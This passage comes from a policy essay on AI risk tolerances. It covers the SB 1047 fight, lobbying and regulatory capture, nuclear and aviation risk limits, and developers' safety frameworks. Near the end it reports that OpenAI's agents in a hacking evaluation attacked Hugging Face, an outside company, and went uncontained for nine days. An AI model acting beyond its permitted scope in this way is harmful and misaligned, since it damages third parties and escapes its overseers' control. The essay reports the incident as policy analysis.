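Wiener accepted much of this on 15 August. His amendments removed the division and allowed the attorney general to seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the division was removed because "stakeholders" worried about excessive overhead. Maginative's *California's AI Regulation Bill Heads to Assembly Vote After Major Amendments* reported that other critics had doubted the division would have the expertise to regulate such a fast-moving field. Wiener had also told startup founders that he was open to dropping it. Anthropic was therefore an important voice for removing the division, but not the only one.

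The amendments left more public capacity in place than Anthropic had proposed. The Government Operations Agency, which was to have housed the division, took over updating the threshold, issuing safety guidance and writing rules for auditors, and the auditor rules became binding. The supervising board grew from five members to nine, to include experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. The cut in enforcement was probably more damaging than the loss of the division. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* attributed the cut to a request from Anthropic and said it "significantly decreases the protective power" of the bill.

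On 21 August Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic (2024) was not certain of this. He still worried about the agency's power over auditors and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm. He wrote that detailed rules would be premature in 2024 but might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", once best practices had matured. In November 2026, two years and three months later, Amodei proposed a regulator that could block models. Unlike many people who ask for delay, he said how long it should last, and he asked for tougher rules roughly on time.

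#### OpenAI's letter and the veto

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day to oppose the bill. It argued that federal agencies, including NIST and the US AI Safety Institute, had the "resources and knowledge" to manage the risks, and that states would compete with them for scarce specialists and dilute "already limited expertise". It endorsed a bill in Congress to support the institute. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

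OpenAI's worry about competition for staff was reasonable, since few people can test frontier models and a state could hardly match the pay at a frontier company. But the federal institute had no power to regulate, so OpenAI was supporting a body that could study its models while opposing one that could help constrain them. It also cited Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, as Wiener had warned a Republican president would, and the institute's bill, which Congress never passed. OpenAI listed the Seoul Declaration too, which came from the summit where governments made a pledge on risk thresholds that they later let lapse.

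Some people outside the industry also opposed the bill, including Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford AI researcher. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote that even the amended version had "substantial problems". But within the industry, Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, said in August that California should probably pass it.

The legislature passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill singled out large and expensive models even though smaller ones might be equally dangerous, and that it did not consider whether a system operated in a risky setting. He wanted rules that followed "empirical evidence and science". He did not say that state officials were incompetent to oversee AI, and he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

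Newsom's request for more evidence resembles the trade groups' advice to wait, but it does not prove that they persuaded him, since he had been publicly warning against over-regulation since at least May. Exactly one year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a narrower law that relies mainly on transparency. A Frontier Model Division that began hiring in 2025 would by now have had almost two years to gain the experience that Anthropic said the division lacked.

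### Pre-emption and campaign money

After SB 1047 the dispute moved to Washington, where companies sought federal pre-emption, meaning a national law that overrides state ones. One national rule has advantages, because a developer sells the same model in every state and fifty definitions of a dangerous model would mostly create legal work. But a company that wants better oversight can ask Congress to override state rules only when federal rules take effect, because overriding them earlier would leave nobody with authority in the meantime.

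The proposal that came closest to passing in 2025 took the latter course. In May the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, with no federal safety law to replace it. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the moratorium. Amodei opposed it in the *New York Times*, calling it too blunt and asking for a federal transparency standard. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

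That March, OpenAI had instead asked the White House for a voluntary partnership in which companies would work with a federal body and gain relief from state laws. In August it urged Newsom to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed a testing agreement with the federal centre or Europe's code of practice. Both proposals would have given public experts more access to models, but they would also have let companies gain relief from binding state law by joining a voluntary arrangement.

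The Trump administration, like developers, held the states back. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* (2026) noted that administration officials later pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon transparency bills. An administration eager to win a race with China might have done this without any lobbying.

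The AI industry began to spend heavily on elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million. Brockman gave his own money rather than OpenAI's. The network favours light national rules over state ones, and its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI safety bill. Meta set up its own committees to support friendly candidates in state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards and opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes strong federal ones.

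Campaign spending is stronger evidence of a company's motives than a letter about one bill. A company may have good reasons to oppose a particular clause, but spending money to defeat the author of a safety bill is a warning to other legislators who might write one. By the same standard, Anthropic's $20 million is evidence of sincerity, though it also benefits a company that markets itself as careful.

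### OpenAI's changing requests

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license any AI effort above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke the licence. He also proposed safety standards and independent audits. The following month *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose systems like its own as high-risk under the AI Act.

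Two years later Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman about requiring companies to get approval before releasing a model. Altman said this would be "disastrous". By September 2026 OpenAI was calling for mandatory national regulation, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

The evidence of danger grew between 2023 and 2025, so if Altman had been changing his mind about a regulator because of what he learned, he should have become keener on licensing. Instead, his testimony became less favourable to it, as did the political mood. OpenAI called for mandatory rules after its agents had hacked outside companies, when both the evidence and the mood favoured regulation, so it is difficult to tell which the company was following.

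### What researchers have found

Political scientists call the general problem regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) studied it in American AI policy in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* and defined it as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry's influence on policymakers. Influence alone does not count as capture, because regulators need what companies know, and a bad policy that officials reached without industry's influence does not count either.

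They interviewed 17 experts anonymously in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities and civil society, and none was a current employee of a company that builds general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which were at work. Setting the agenda came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, and managing the information that reaches officials in 9.

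Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. In the traditional theory of capture, by contrast, established firms welcome strict rules that keep newcomers out. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had already been captured. The interviews show what informed people suspected, but not how often the influence worked, and Wei and colleagues finished them before the main fight over SB 1047. Leaving out the companies made it easier for the experts to speak freely, but it meant nobody could explain a lobbying position from the inside.

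Their recommendations include more technical expertise in government. Officials who cannot test a model must rely on its developer for information, and the developer can then shape what they think is practical. Developers give this lack of expertise as their reason for setting risk tolerances themselves, but it also helps them influence who will set those tolerances next.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, drew up a list of 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 news articles about the AI Act negotiations and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. Narratives that portray regulation as unnecessary or as a threat to innovation were among the most common patterns. Such narratives were widespread in this coverage, but the count cannot show how much they changed policy, because the study does not compare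 policy with what governments would have done without them, and news articles favour conflict.

Yew and Judge (2025) argued in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that evaluation frameworks and alignment techniques, which developers present as safety measures, also serve as "mechanisms of legal influence". An evaluation that helps a developer resist a rule may still be a good evaluation.

Fear of capture can also serve the opponents of regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued against a central government regulator because AI companies might capture it, as might professions that AI threatens, such as law and medicine. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described industry alleging capture in order to oppose regulation. Wei and colleagues also doubted that some companies making the accusation were sincere. The risk is real,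 but it calls for disclosure rules and independent funding, which would protect a regulator without preventing its creation.

### Opposing a bill or opposing oversight

Developers reply that they opposed particular bills, not oversight. In 2024 OpenAI supported the "intent" behind some of SB 1047's provisions, Meta said it shared Wiener's goals, and Anthropic offered pages of replacement text. Bills are often bad, and a company that understands the technology may be the first to notice the problems.

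Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company which sincerely wants oversight would oppose half of all AI safety bills because of their flaws, while one that wants to avoid oversight would oppose 95%. Opposing one bill then multiplies the odds that a company wants to avoid oversight by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. Opposing five in a row multiplies them by 1.9⁵, or about 25. The defence that a company objects only to a bill's flaws is therefore reasonable for one bill but weak for a long series.

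Support for a binding bill is strong evidence that a company is sincere, because a company avoiding oversight would rarely give it. In the example, such a company backs 5% of bills and a sincere one backs half, so an endorsement is ten times as likely to come from a sincere company. Real endorsements are weaker evidence, because a company can wait until a bill is mild or likely to pass before backing it, and can use a mild law as a reason against a stricter one.

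Voluntary promises are weaker still. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House accord, which calls for outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord "formalizes industry self-regulation" as Washington's response to the year's safety failures. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Officials who agree with Sacks have less reason to write a law.

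### The record by company

The table shows what four companies, or their leaders, asked for and what they opposed.

| Company | Asked for public capacity or power | Opposed public power | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Compulsory safety protocols (2024), SB 53 (2025), regulators able to block models (2026) | Frontier Model Division and most enforcement before harm (2024) | Both |
| OpenAI | Licensing agency (2023), federal institute (2024), more support for the testing centre and mandatory national rules (2026) | SB 1047 (2024), prior approval and separate state rules (2025) | Both |
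| Google | International oversight body (2026) | SB 1047 (2024), state regulation (2025) | Both |
| Meta | Joint work with governments on testing standards (2024), but no regulator | SB 1047 (2024), state regulation (2025) | Opposed |

Anthropic comes closest to passing the test, although it failed in July 2024, when it cited officials' inexperience as a reason not to create the division. It has since endorsed SB 53 and opposed the moratorium, against the wishes of much of its industry. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, after the state Senate had passed the bill 37 to 0 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The bill created no new regulator, so the endorsement is little evidence of whether Anthropic would accept one. Amodei's later proposal for a regulator that can block models is stronger evidence. The details of the company's draft bill will show how serious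 he was, and thezvi reports that the draft would make blocking very hard.

OpenAI has consistently supported public expertise but has been inconsistent about giving public bodies power. It asked for a licensing agency when none was likely, and opposed a state law that was close to passing. A preference for national rules would explain much of this record, so it does not prove bad faith. Still, the company's call for mandatory rules deserves little credit until it supports a specific bill that would bind it, such as the House bill that would make NSA reviews compulsory.

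Google's policy staff opposed state rules, while Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, advocated an independent body partly modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, Business Standard reported in August 2026. Such an international body would need a treaty, so Google can support the idea for years without having to follow the body's rules.

Meta fails the test. It cited the absence of standards when it opposed a law that would have helped create them, then backed a ten-year ban on state regulation and paid for campaigns, without proposing a public body to do the work instead. It has relied on the developers' argument less than the others have, though, so it has less to answer for.

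## How much expertise the choice of a tolerance requires

Anthropic objected in 2024 that California's proposed oversight body would lack experience of building frontier models, assuming that a public body must understand the technology well before it can limit the risks. Some critics reject that assumption. They say that estimating a risk takes technical skill, but that deciding whether to accept it is a judgement about values, which engineers have no special standing to make for everyone else.

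### Values inside a formula

More tests can help engineers work out whether a filter stops 80% or 95% of dangerous requests, but no test will settle a disagreement between citizens about whether a hundred expected deaths a year are acceptable.

Engineers have sometimes had to write such judgements into their formulas. In 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), drafted trial limits for the risk from reactors. Its members thought one accident that killed many people was worse than many small accidents with the same total, so they raised the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2. A thousand accidents with one death each then count as 1,000 deaths, while a single accident that kills a thousand people counts as

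1,000¹·² ≈ 4,000.

In the invented example of an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people, the same exponent would raise the expected toll from 100 deaths a year to about 1,600. The committee could have chosen an exponent of 1 or 1.5 instead, and no experiment would have shown that choice to be wrong. In the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, Hossein Nourbakhsh called setting such criteria "predominantly social and political" and treated calculating risk as a technical task.

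### A limit nobody can measure against

Developers can accept that distinction and still object that a limit is useful only if somebody can tell whether a model is within it. If a regulator can't judge whether a company's risk estimate is better than a critic's, it can't enforce the limit, and the company can keep choosing assumptions under which its model passes.

Risk estimates can change a lot even in mature industries. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a campaign group critical of nuclear regulation, compared two plants in Tennessee, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, which share a design and an owner. Analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times more likely to have an accident than Sequoyah, and later that it was only twice as likely. Suppose that Sequoyah's chance of an accident was one in 30,000 a year and the limit was one in 10,000. Watts Bar would have failed under the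 first estimate, at about one in 2,300, and passed under the second, at one in 15,000, even if nobody had changed the plant.

The objection is serious because AI risks are harder to calculate than the risks of reactor accidents. But it is not decisive, because nuclear regulators did useful work for about three decades without measurable limits.

### Licensing reactors without a number

In 1954 Congress authorized the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to regulate civilian nuclear power and required "adequate protection" of the public, without defining the phrase. Two years later the AEC told Congress that it would try to identify every accident that could release dangerous amounts of radioactive material, make such accidents improbable, and use containment and isolation to protect the public if one happened anyway.

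The AEC's engineers could not calculate the probabilities. They imagined severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions, and checked whether the plant could withstand them. They also required several layers of protection, an approach called defence in depth, so that the failure of one would not be a disaster. When they found that a plant posed no "undue risk", they did not say how much risk remained. Nobody had a method for calculating it until October 1975, when the NRC, which had just taken over the AEC's regulatory work, published the Reactor Safety Study. Its analysts traced chains of failures, such as a broken pipe followed by a pump that does not start, and combined the probabilities along each chain.

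In March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The Reactor Safety Study had put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then, so the study's estimate implied only about a 2.5% chance of a melt over that period. The accident may have been bad luck, or the estimate may have been too low. A presidential commission recommended that the NRC explain its safety objectives more clearly, and the advisory committee urged the NRC to consider numerical goals.

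### How the NRC derived its goals

The NRC held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, universities and public interest groups. It published draft goals in 1982, began testing a revised version in 1983, and adopted the final one in August 1986, when about 100 power reactors already had licences. The final policy has two qualitative goals. People near a plant should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health", and the risk to society should be comparable to or below that of other ways of generating electricity and should not add significantly to other risks.

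The NRC then gave two numerical objectives. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of a quick death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer. In the 1980s an American had roughly a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year and a 2 in 1,000 chance of dying of cancer, so the limits came to

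0.0005 × 0.001 = 0.0000005, or one in 2 million a year, for quick deaths, and

0.002 × 0.001 = 0.000002, or one in 500,000 a year, for cancer.

The NRC had to choose the 0.1%, because accident and cancer rates alone don't determine it. It defended the figure by saying that people living near a plant would then have "no special concern" about it. Many in the industry wanted 1%. Chauncey Starr, of the industry's research institute, had proposed an upper bound of about one in 10,000 a year, which he compared with the ordinary risks of living, although he wanted designers to aim much lower. That bound is 200 times the NRC's figure for quick deaths, though both could have been set using the same accident statistics.

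The NRC also chose which harms to count. The advisory committee had discussed the loss of farmland or an important aquifer but proposed no limit on such losses, and the 1986 objectives cover only deaths. When reactors melted down at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes, though nobody died soon afterward from radiation. A plant could meet both American objectives and still expose a region to that kind of loss.

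### Whether the goals bound anyone

The objection about measurement proved partly right. In 1990 the NRC's commissioners decided that risk calculations were still too uncertain for the numerical objectives to serve as licensing standards, and plants had to comply with detailed regulations instead. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan's comparison of four industries, states that the NRC requires operators to keep the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 a year, but the NRC's history describes that figure as a benchmark for judging regulations.

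In 1986 the commissioners also proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, without defining "large." The agency's staff spent years trying to define it, then gave up in 1993 after concluding that any definition combined with that frequency would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives.

The goals still guided the NRC, which used figures that engineers could calculate more easily in place of the health objectives. It wanted the chance of core damage to be below one in 10,000 a year, and the chance that containment would fail after core damage to be no more than one in ten. In the 1990s its staff used such figures to decide whether a proposed safety improvement to existing plants was substantial enough to justify examining its costs. Plants did not have to prove that they met the goals, but the goals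 affected what the NRC could ask of them.

This precedent is encouraging for AI, but it has a large gap. The NRC's 1983 policy left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of its goals because there was no basis for measuring those risks, though the agency promised to keep them very low by other means. A terrorist who uses an AI model to make a pathogen poses a risk more like sabotage than equipment failure. A public body might therefore have to govern the misuse of AI as the AEC governed reactors before 1975, by requiring layers of protection and making pessimistic assumptions, while admitting that it could not calculate the remaining risk.

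### Britain's public inquiry

Britain set its numerical limits more publicly. In the early 1980s the state electricity board applied to build a pressurised water reactor, Sizewell B, on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, a planning lawyer, led the public inquiry from January 1983 to March 1985, according to the catalogue entry for Layfield (1987), *Sizewell B Public Inquiry*. He recommended that the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publish guidelines on tolerable risk, because "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk".

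The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* on 4 February 1988, and a minister told the House of Lords that it was a contribution to public discussion (Hansard, 1988). HSE wrote that final judgements about tolerable risk were "not matters for experts alone". It said those judgements also belonged to the people who had to bear the risk, and that experts owed them good technical advice. HSE acknowledged that many experts had thought the calculations too uncertain and difficult for the public to grasp. It revised the document in 1992 after public comments and a second inquiry.

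HSE separated "tolerable" from "acceptable". People tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of some benefit and trust somebody to control it and keep reducing it. They accept a risk when they are content to leave it roughly as it is. The limits follow that distinction, and comparisons with familiar dangers give a sense of their size:

| Chance of death each year | HSE's limit | A familiar risk of about that size |
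|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Most a worker should face | Work in the riskier jobs in industries such as mining |
| 1 in 10,000 | Most a member of the public should face from any large industrial plant | Traffic accidents |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for the public near a new nuclear station | Accidents at work in the safest industries |
| 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable | A gas fire or explosion at home |

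Between the highest tolerable level and the broadly acceptable one, the "as low as reasonably practicable" principle applies.

The institutions also divided the work between laypeople and specialists. A commission of nine members representing employers, employees, local authorities and the public oversaw HSE. A minister appointed the commission's chairman. HSE had about 4,500 employees, mostly inspectors and technical experts. The commission had a say in the general policy, which HSE applied to each plant, but it could not tell HSE how to decide a particular licence.

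The limits have lasted better than a technical test would have. HSE's inspectors first published their principles for assessing reactors in 1979 and had to amend them in 1988, partly to remove inconsistencies with the electricity board's design criteria. A limit of a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year does not depend on the type of reactor, and HSE increasingly applied the same approach to other industries. The durability of such limits partly answers Amodei's worry that governments are too slow for AI. A government that took four years to choose a limit on the risk of death would not have to choose again for each new model, though testers would have to repeat their work.

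### Boeing and the cost of relying on the company

After choosing a limit, a regulator can lack the expertise to check that companies meet it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long lacked the staff and specialised knowledge to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. By the time of the 737 MAX, roughly 45 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 such employees at Boeing.

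The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Bad readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total. A review panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

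In September 2020 the majority staff of the House transportation committee found that Boeing had withheld important information, including a 2012 simulator test in which a company pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. The staff also described FAA managers overruling their own specialists after Boeing objected. By contrast, an advisory committee to the Transportation Department had judged in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and needed improvement rather than replacement. Congress kept delegation but tightened it that December. Among other changes, the FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before delegating certain safety-critical work.

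The FAA already had a tolerance for catastrophic failures of one in a billion flight-hours. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes in its lifetime. If the fleet flew 500 million hours, that would be one crash every 33 million hours, about 30 times the permitted rate. The FAA warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

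People who favour the developers' argument can say that an inexperienced AI regulator would end up like the FAA, approving what companies tell it, and that is a real danger. But MCAS was also a case of a company judging its own product under commercial pressure, and the FAA's weakness was in checking the work. A legislature can choose a limit without being able to read an engineering analysis, but it still needs inspectors who can read one and who can refuse the company.

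### Which came first

In nuclear power and aviation, governments had authority long before they had numerical limits:

| Regulator | Power over the industry | Numerical limit or goal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear | 1954 | 1986 | 32 years |
| British nuclear | 1959 | 1988 | 29 years |
| US aviation | 1926 | 1982 | 56 years |

The aviation date is that of the FAA guidance setting out the one-in-a-billion standard. These gaps do not measure how long a government needs to produce a number, since officials were not trying to produce one for most of that time. Accidents often prompted them to act. Behrens and Özcan found that several industries acquired thresholds late. They cited American dams, for which Congress passed safety legislation in 1978 after several major failures. The rules for recombinant DNA took only 23 months, but they set no numerical limit on risk.

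Authority did help to produce expertise in nuclear power. The AEC paid for the Reactor Safety Study, and the NRC developed the study's methods further because it had to make decisions about real plants. But the AEC already had expertise in 1954. It had taken over the wartime atomic bomb programme, owned the national laboratories and employed many of the country's reactor specialists. The state knew more about reactors than the companies it was about to license, whereas frontier AI companies know more about their systems than the state does.

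The AEC had expertise but also a conflict of interest, because Congress had told it to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. Congress split the agency in 1974 partly for that reason. The FAA shows that a public body can also lose expertise while keeping its authority. Britain's AI Security Institute has built expertise in three years without any power to regulate, so governments need not follow the nuclear sequence. The cases show that a public body can begin with rough rules, before it can calculate the risk, if it has competent engineers and enough independence to use their expertise.

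### Who experts and the public think should choose

The survey of experts by Schuett and colleagues asked directly who should set AI thresholds. The team invited 379 people, 268 from a network run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Of the 166 who took part, between 126 and 128 answered this question. They rated each proposal from −2 to +2:

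| Who should set thresholds | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

The experts disliked the developers' interim role but did not want governments to make the decision either. Their preferred panel resembles the British commission more than it does the NRC. The ranking is suggestive at best, because fewer than half the invited experts took part and nearly a third of those who gave a location lived in the United States.

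The experts most supported taking advice from academic and research institutions (1.43), followed by civil society (1.28), AI companies (1.12), people affected by the risks (1.04) and the general public (0.66). Some respondents worried that laypeople lacked the technical knowledge to contribute much. That is a good reason not to ask laypeople whether a model can make a pathogen, but a weaker reason to exclude them from deciding how many deaths to risk.

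The respondents' views on measurement are close to the NRC's in 1990. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify thresholds (1.56, the highest score in the survey) and governments to be able to enforce them (1.46). But they were neutral (0.00) on a strict rule against companies releasing models above a risk threshold, mainly because they distrusted the risk estimates.

They also leaned towards basing AI limits on those of other industries (0.61), while agreeing that such limits may not suit AI (0.82). One reason they may not is the number of people exposed. HSE's broadly acceptable risk of one in a million a year was a limit for individuals. A plant that exposes 10,000 neighbours to that risk would be expected to cause one death a century, while an AI model that exposes all eight billion people to it would be expected to cause 8,000 deaths a year.

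Schuett and colleagues also reported a public consultation, but it drew only 45 participants, who had to find it on an OECD website. Larger polls have mostly asked about trust. In a Pew Research Center survey of American adults published in April 2025, 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or none that the government would regulate it effectively. Those answers do not show what chance of catastrophe, if any, people would accept.

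Polling people for a numerical tolerance might not reveal much, because few people have a feel for one in a million. HSE suggested picturing it as one particular grain in a pound of sugar. A citizens' panel could hear from experts who disagree, compare AI with risks its members already run, and choose between options described by their benefits as well as their expected deaths. The Cambridge residents who reviewed recombinant DNA research did something similar in about six months, though few of them were scientists.

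## Whether developers are competent to choose

The weaknesses of public bodies support the developers' argument only if developers do better. If a new agency might fail to recognise a poor safety argument, so might the company that wrote it. Developers have published safety frameworks since late 2023, so there is now a record of how well they estimate risks, judge which are acceptable, and keep to those judgements.

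### How much harm is too much

Most developers state the condition for releasing a dangerous model in words rather than numbers. OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, and Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" potential harms, according to a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that all three belong to. The adverbs define how much risk is acceptable, and each company decides when it has satisfied them.

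Companies are a little more specific about the harms they have in mind. In the table, the Anthropic row comes from the Anthropic policy that took effect in July 2026, and the OpenAI row comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The other rows rely on METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and a November 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 open letter.

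| Developer and date of framework | Harm it wants to prevent | Chance of that harm it would accept | Basis for its thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" | Not stated | Analysis of how people or AI systems could cause the harm |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "the death or grave injury of thousands of people", or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated | Five published criteria and expert advice |
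| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "severe harm" | Not stated | "ongoing analysis" of the routes to harm |
| Meta, July 2025 | A "catastrophic outcome", such as the spread of known biological weapons | Not stated | Whether a model would "uniquely enable" the harm |
| xAI, August 2025 | Malicious use and loss of control | Not stated | Scores on two sets of test questions |

xAI does publish numbers, but they describe answers to test questions. Its model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. If a model sits just at that limit and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 20 such questions has a chance of

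1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

of getting at least one answer. Whether the answer would help anybody to kill people is another matter, and the Future of Life Institute pointed out that xAI had not tied the limit to any threat scenario or any particular safeguard. The company's limit on dishonesty is looser still, since a model could lie in 49 cases out of 100 on the chosen test and pass.

OpenAI has two definitions of severe harm. Its 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* referred to severe harm to "many individuals", which the company later specified as thousands. OpenAI explained that it had set a high bar so that the worst risks would get enough attention. In May 2026 it published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. That document follows the California law in setting the bar at more than 50 deaths or $1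 billion of damage from a single incident. The legislature therefore set a lower bar for severe harm than OpenAI had chosen for itself, though neither attached a probability.

In the same document, OpenAI wrote that it estimates the probability as well as the severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also promised not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", but did not say what those levels are.

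Developers can set precise thresholds when they choose to. Anthropic regards AI research as automated when models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. OpenAI's equivalent threshold is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Both companies can observe these things internally, but neither sets a similar figure for how much more likely it would allow a disaster to become.

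### How developers chose their thresholds

The Future of Life Institute found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had explained how it defined its thresholds. The institute campaigns against the development of superintelligence, so it is not a neutral judge. But it compared the frameworks with the European code of practice, which asks for measurable thresholds and a justification, and the documents support the criticism. Anthropic had admitted that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it shared its list of worrying capabilities only with selected organisations.

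OpenAI publishes criteria for deciding which dangers to track. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with earlier tools, and either immediate or impossible to repair. These criteria do not determine how much of any danger is too much. Requiring a danger to be measurable also keeps some of the least understood ones off the main list, including a model's ability to undermine its safeguards.

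Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons shows how a company can change its own risk tolerance. In February 2026 the threshold applied to models that could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team to cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Anthropic revised it in May, and by July it applied to models that could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. It also now covered any disaster comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Including smaller disasters makes the threshold stricter, but requiring that a model could replace a specialist probably makes it looser. Anthropic said that the new version would "better track the threat model of concern", and it may well be right, but it did not need approval from anyone outside the company.

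Developers also disagree about what to compare a model with. In its rules on biological weapons, OpenAI measures the help a model gives against the tools available in 2021. Meta compares it with everything that already exists, including other companies' frontier models. Suppose the limit is an increase of 0.02 percentage points in the yearly chance of an attack, and each new model adds 0.01 points to what its predecessor made possible. The third model would exceed the limit if measured against a fixed baseline. If each model were compared only with those already on sale, every one would pass, even though ten of them would raise the chance by 0.1 points, five times the limit. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep", but also notes that a fixed baseline can handicap a careful company while less careful ones carry on.

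OpenAI allows itself to loosen its risk limits in response to rivals. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had earlier ruled out anything above "medium". The older rule applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the change was smaller than it sounds. OpenAI must also confirm that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, announce the adjustment, and keep stricter safeguards than the rival.

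The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, agrees with the developers' critics about who should decide. It wrote that the final decision on acceptable risk requires "inclusive public discourse" and appropriate governance structures.

### What developers know and what they missed

Developers have their strongest claim to competence in estimating risk. They can test a model throughout its training, before outsiders know it exists, and can see how customers use it after release. OpenAI also sensibly treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users later find ways to get more out of the model.

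Developers have admitted to gaps in their ability to assess risk. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Such omissions make a model look less capable than it is, although Anthropic thought the effect was probably small. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that deciding whether a model had crossed the company's threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI has conceded that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, which gives governments an advantage in that area.

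A more serious gap appeared in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an unreleased model. Between 11 and 13 July, agents running in the test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for the public. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the incident report OpenAI published in August, the company worked out on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them.

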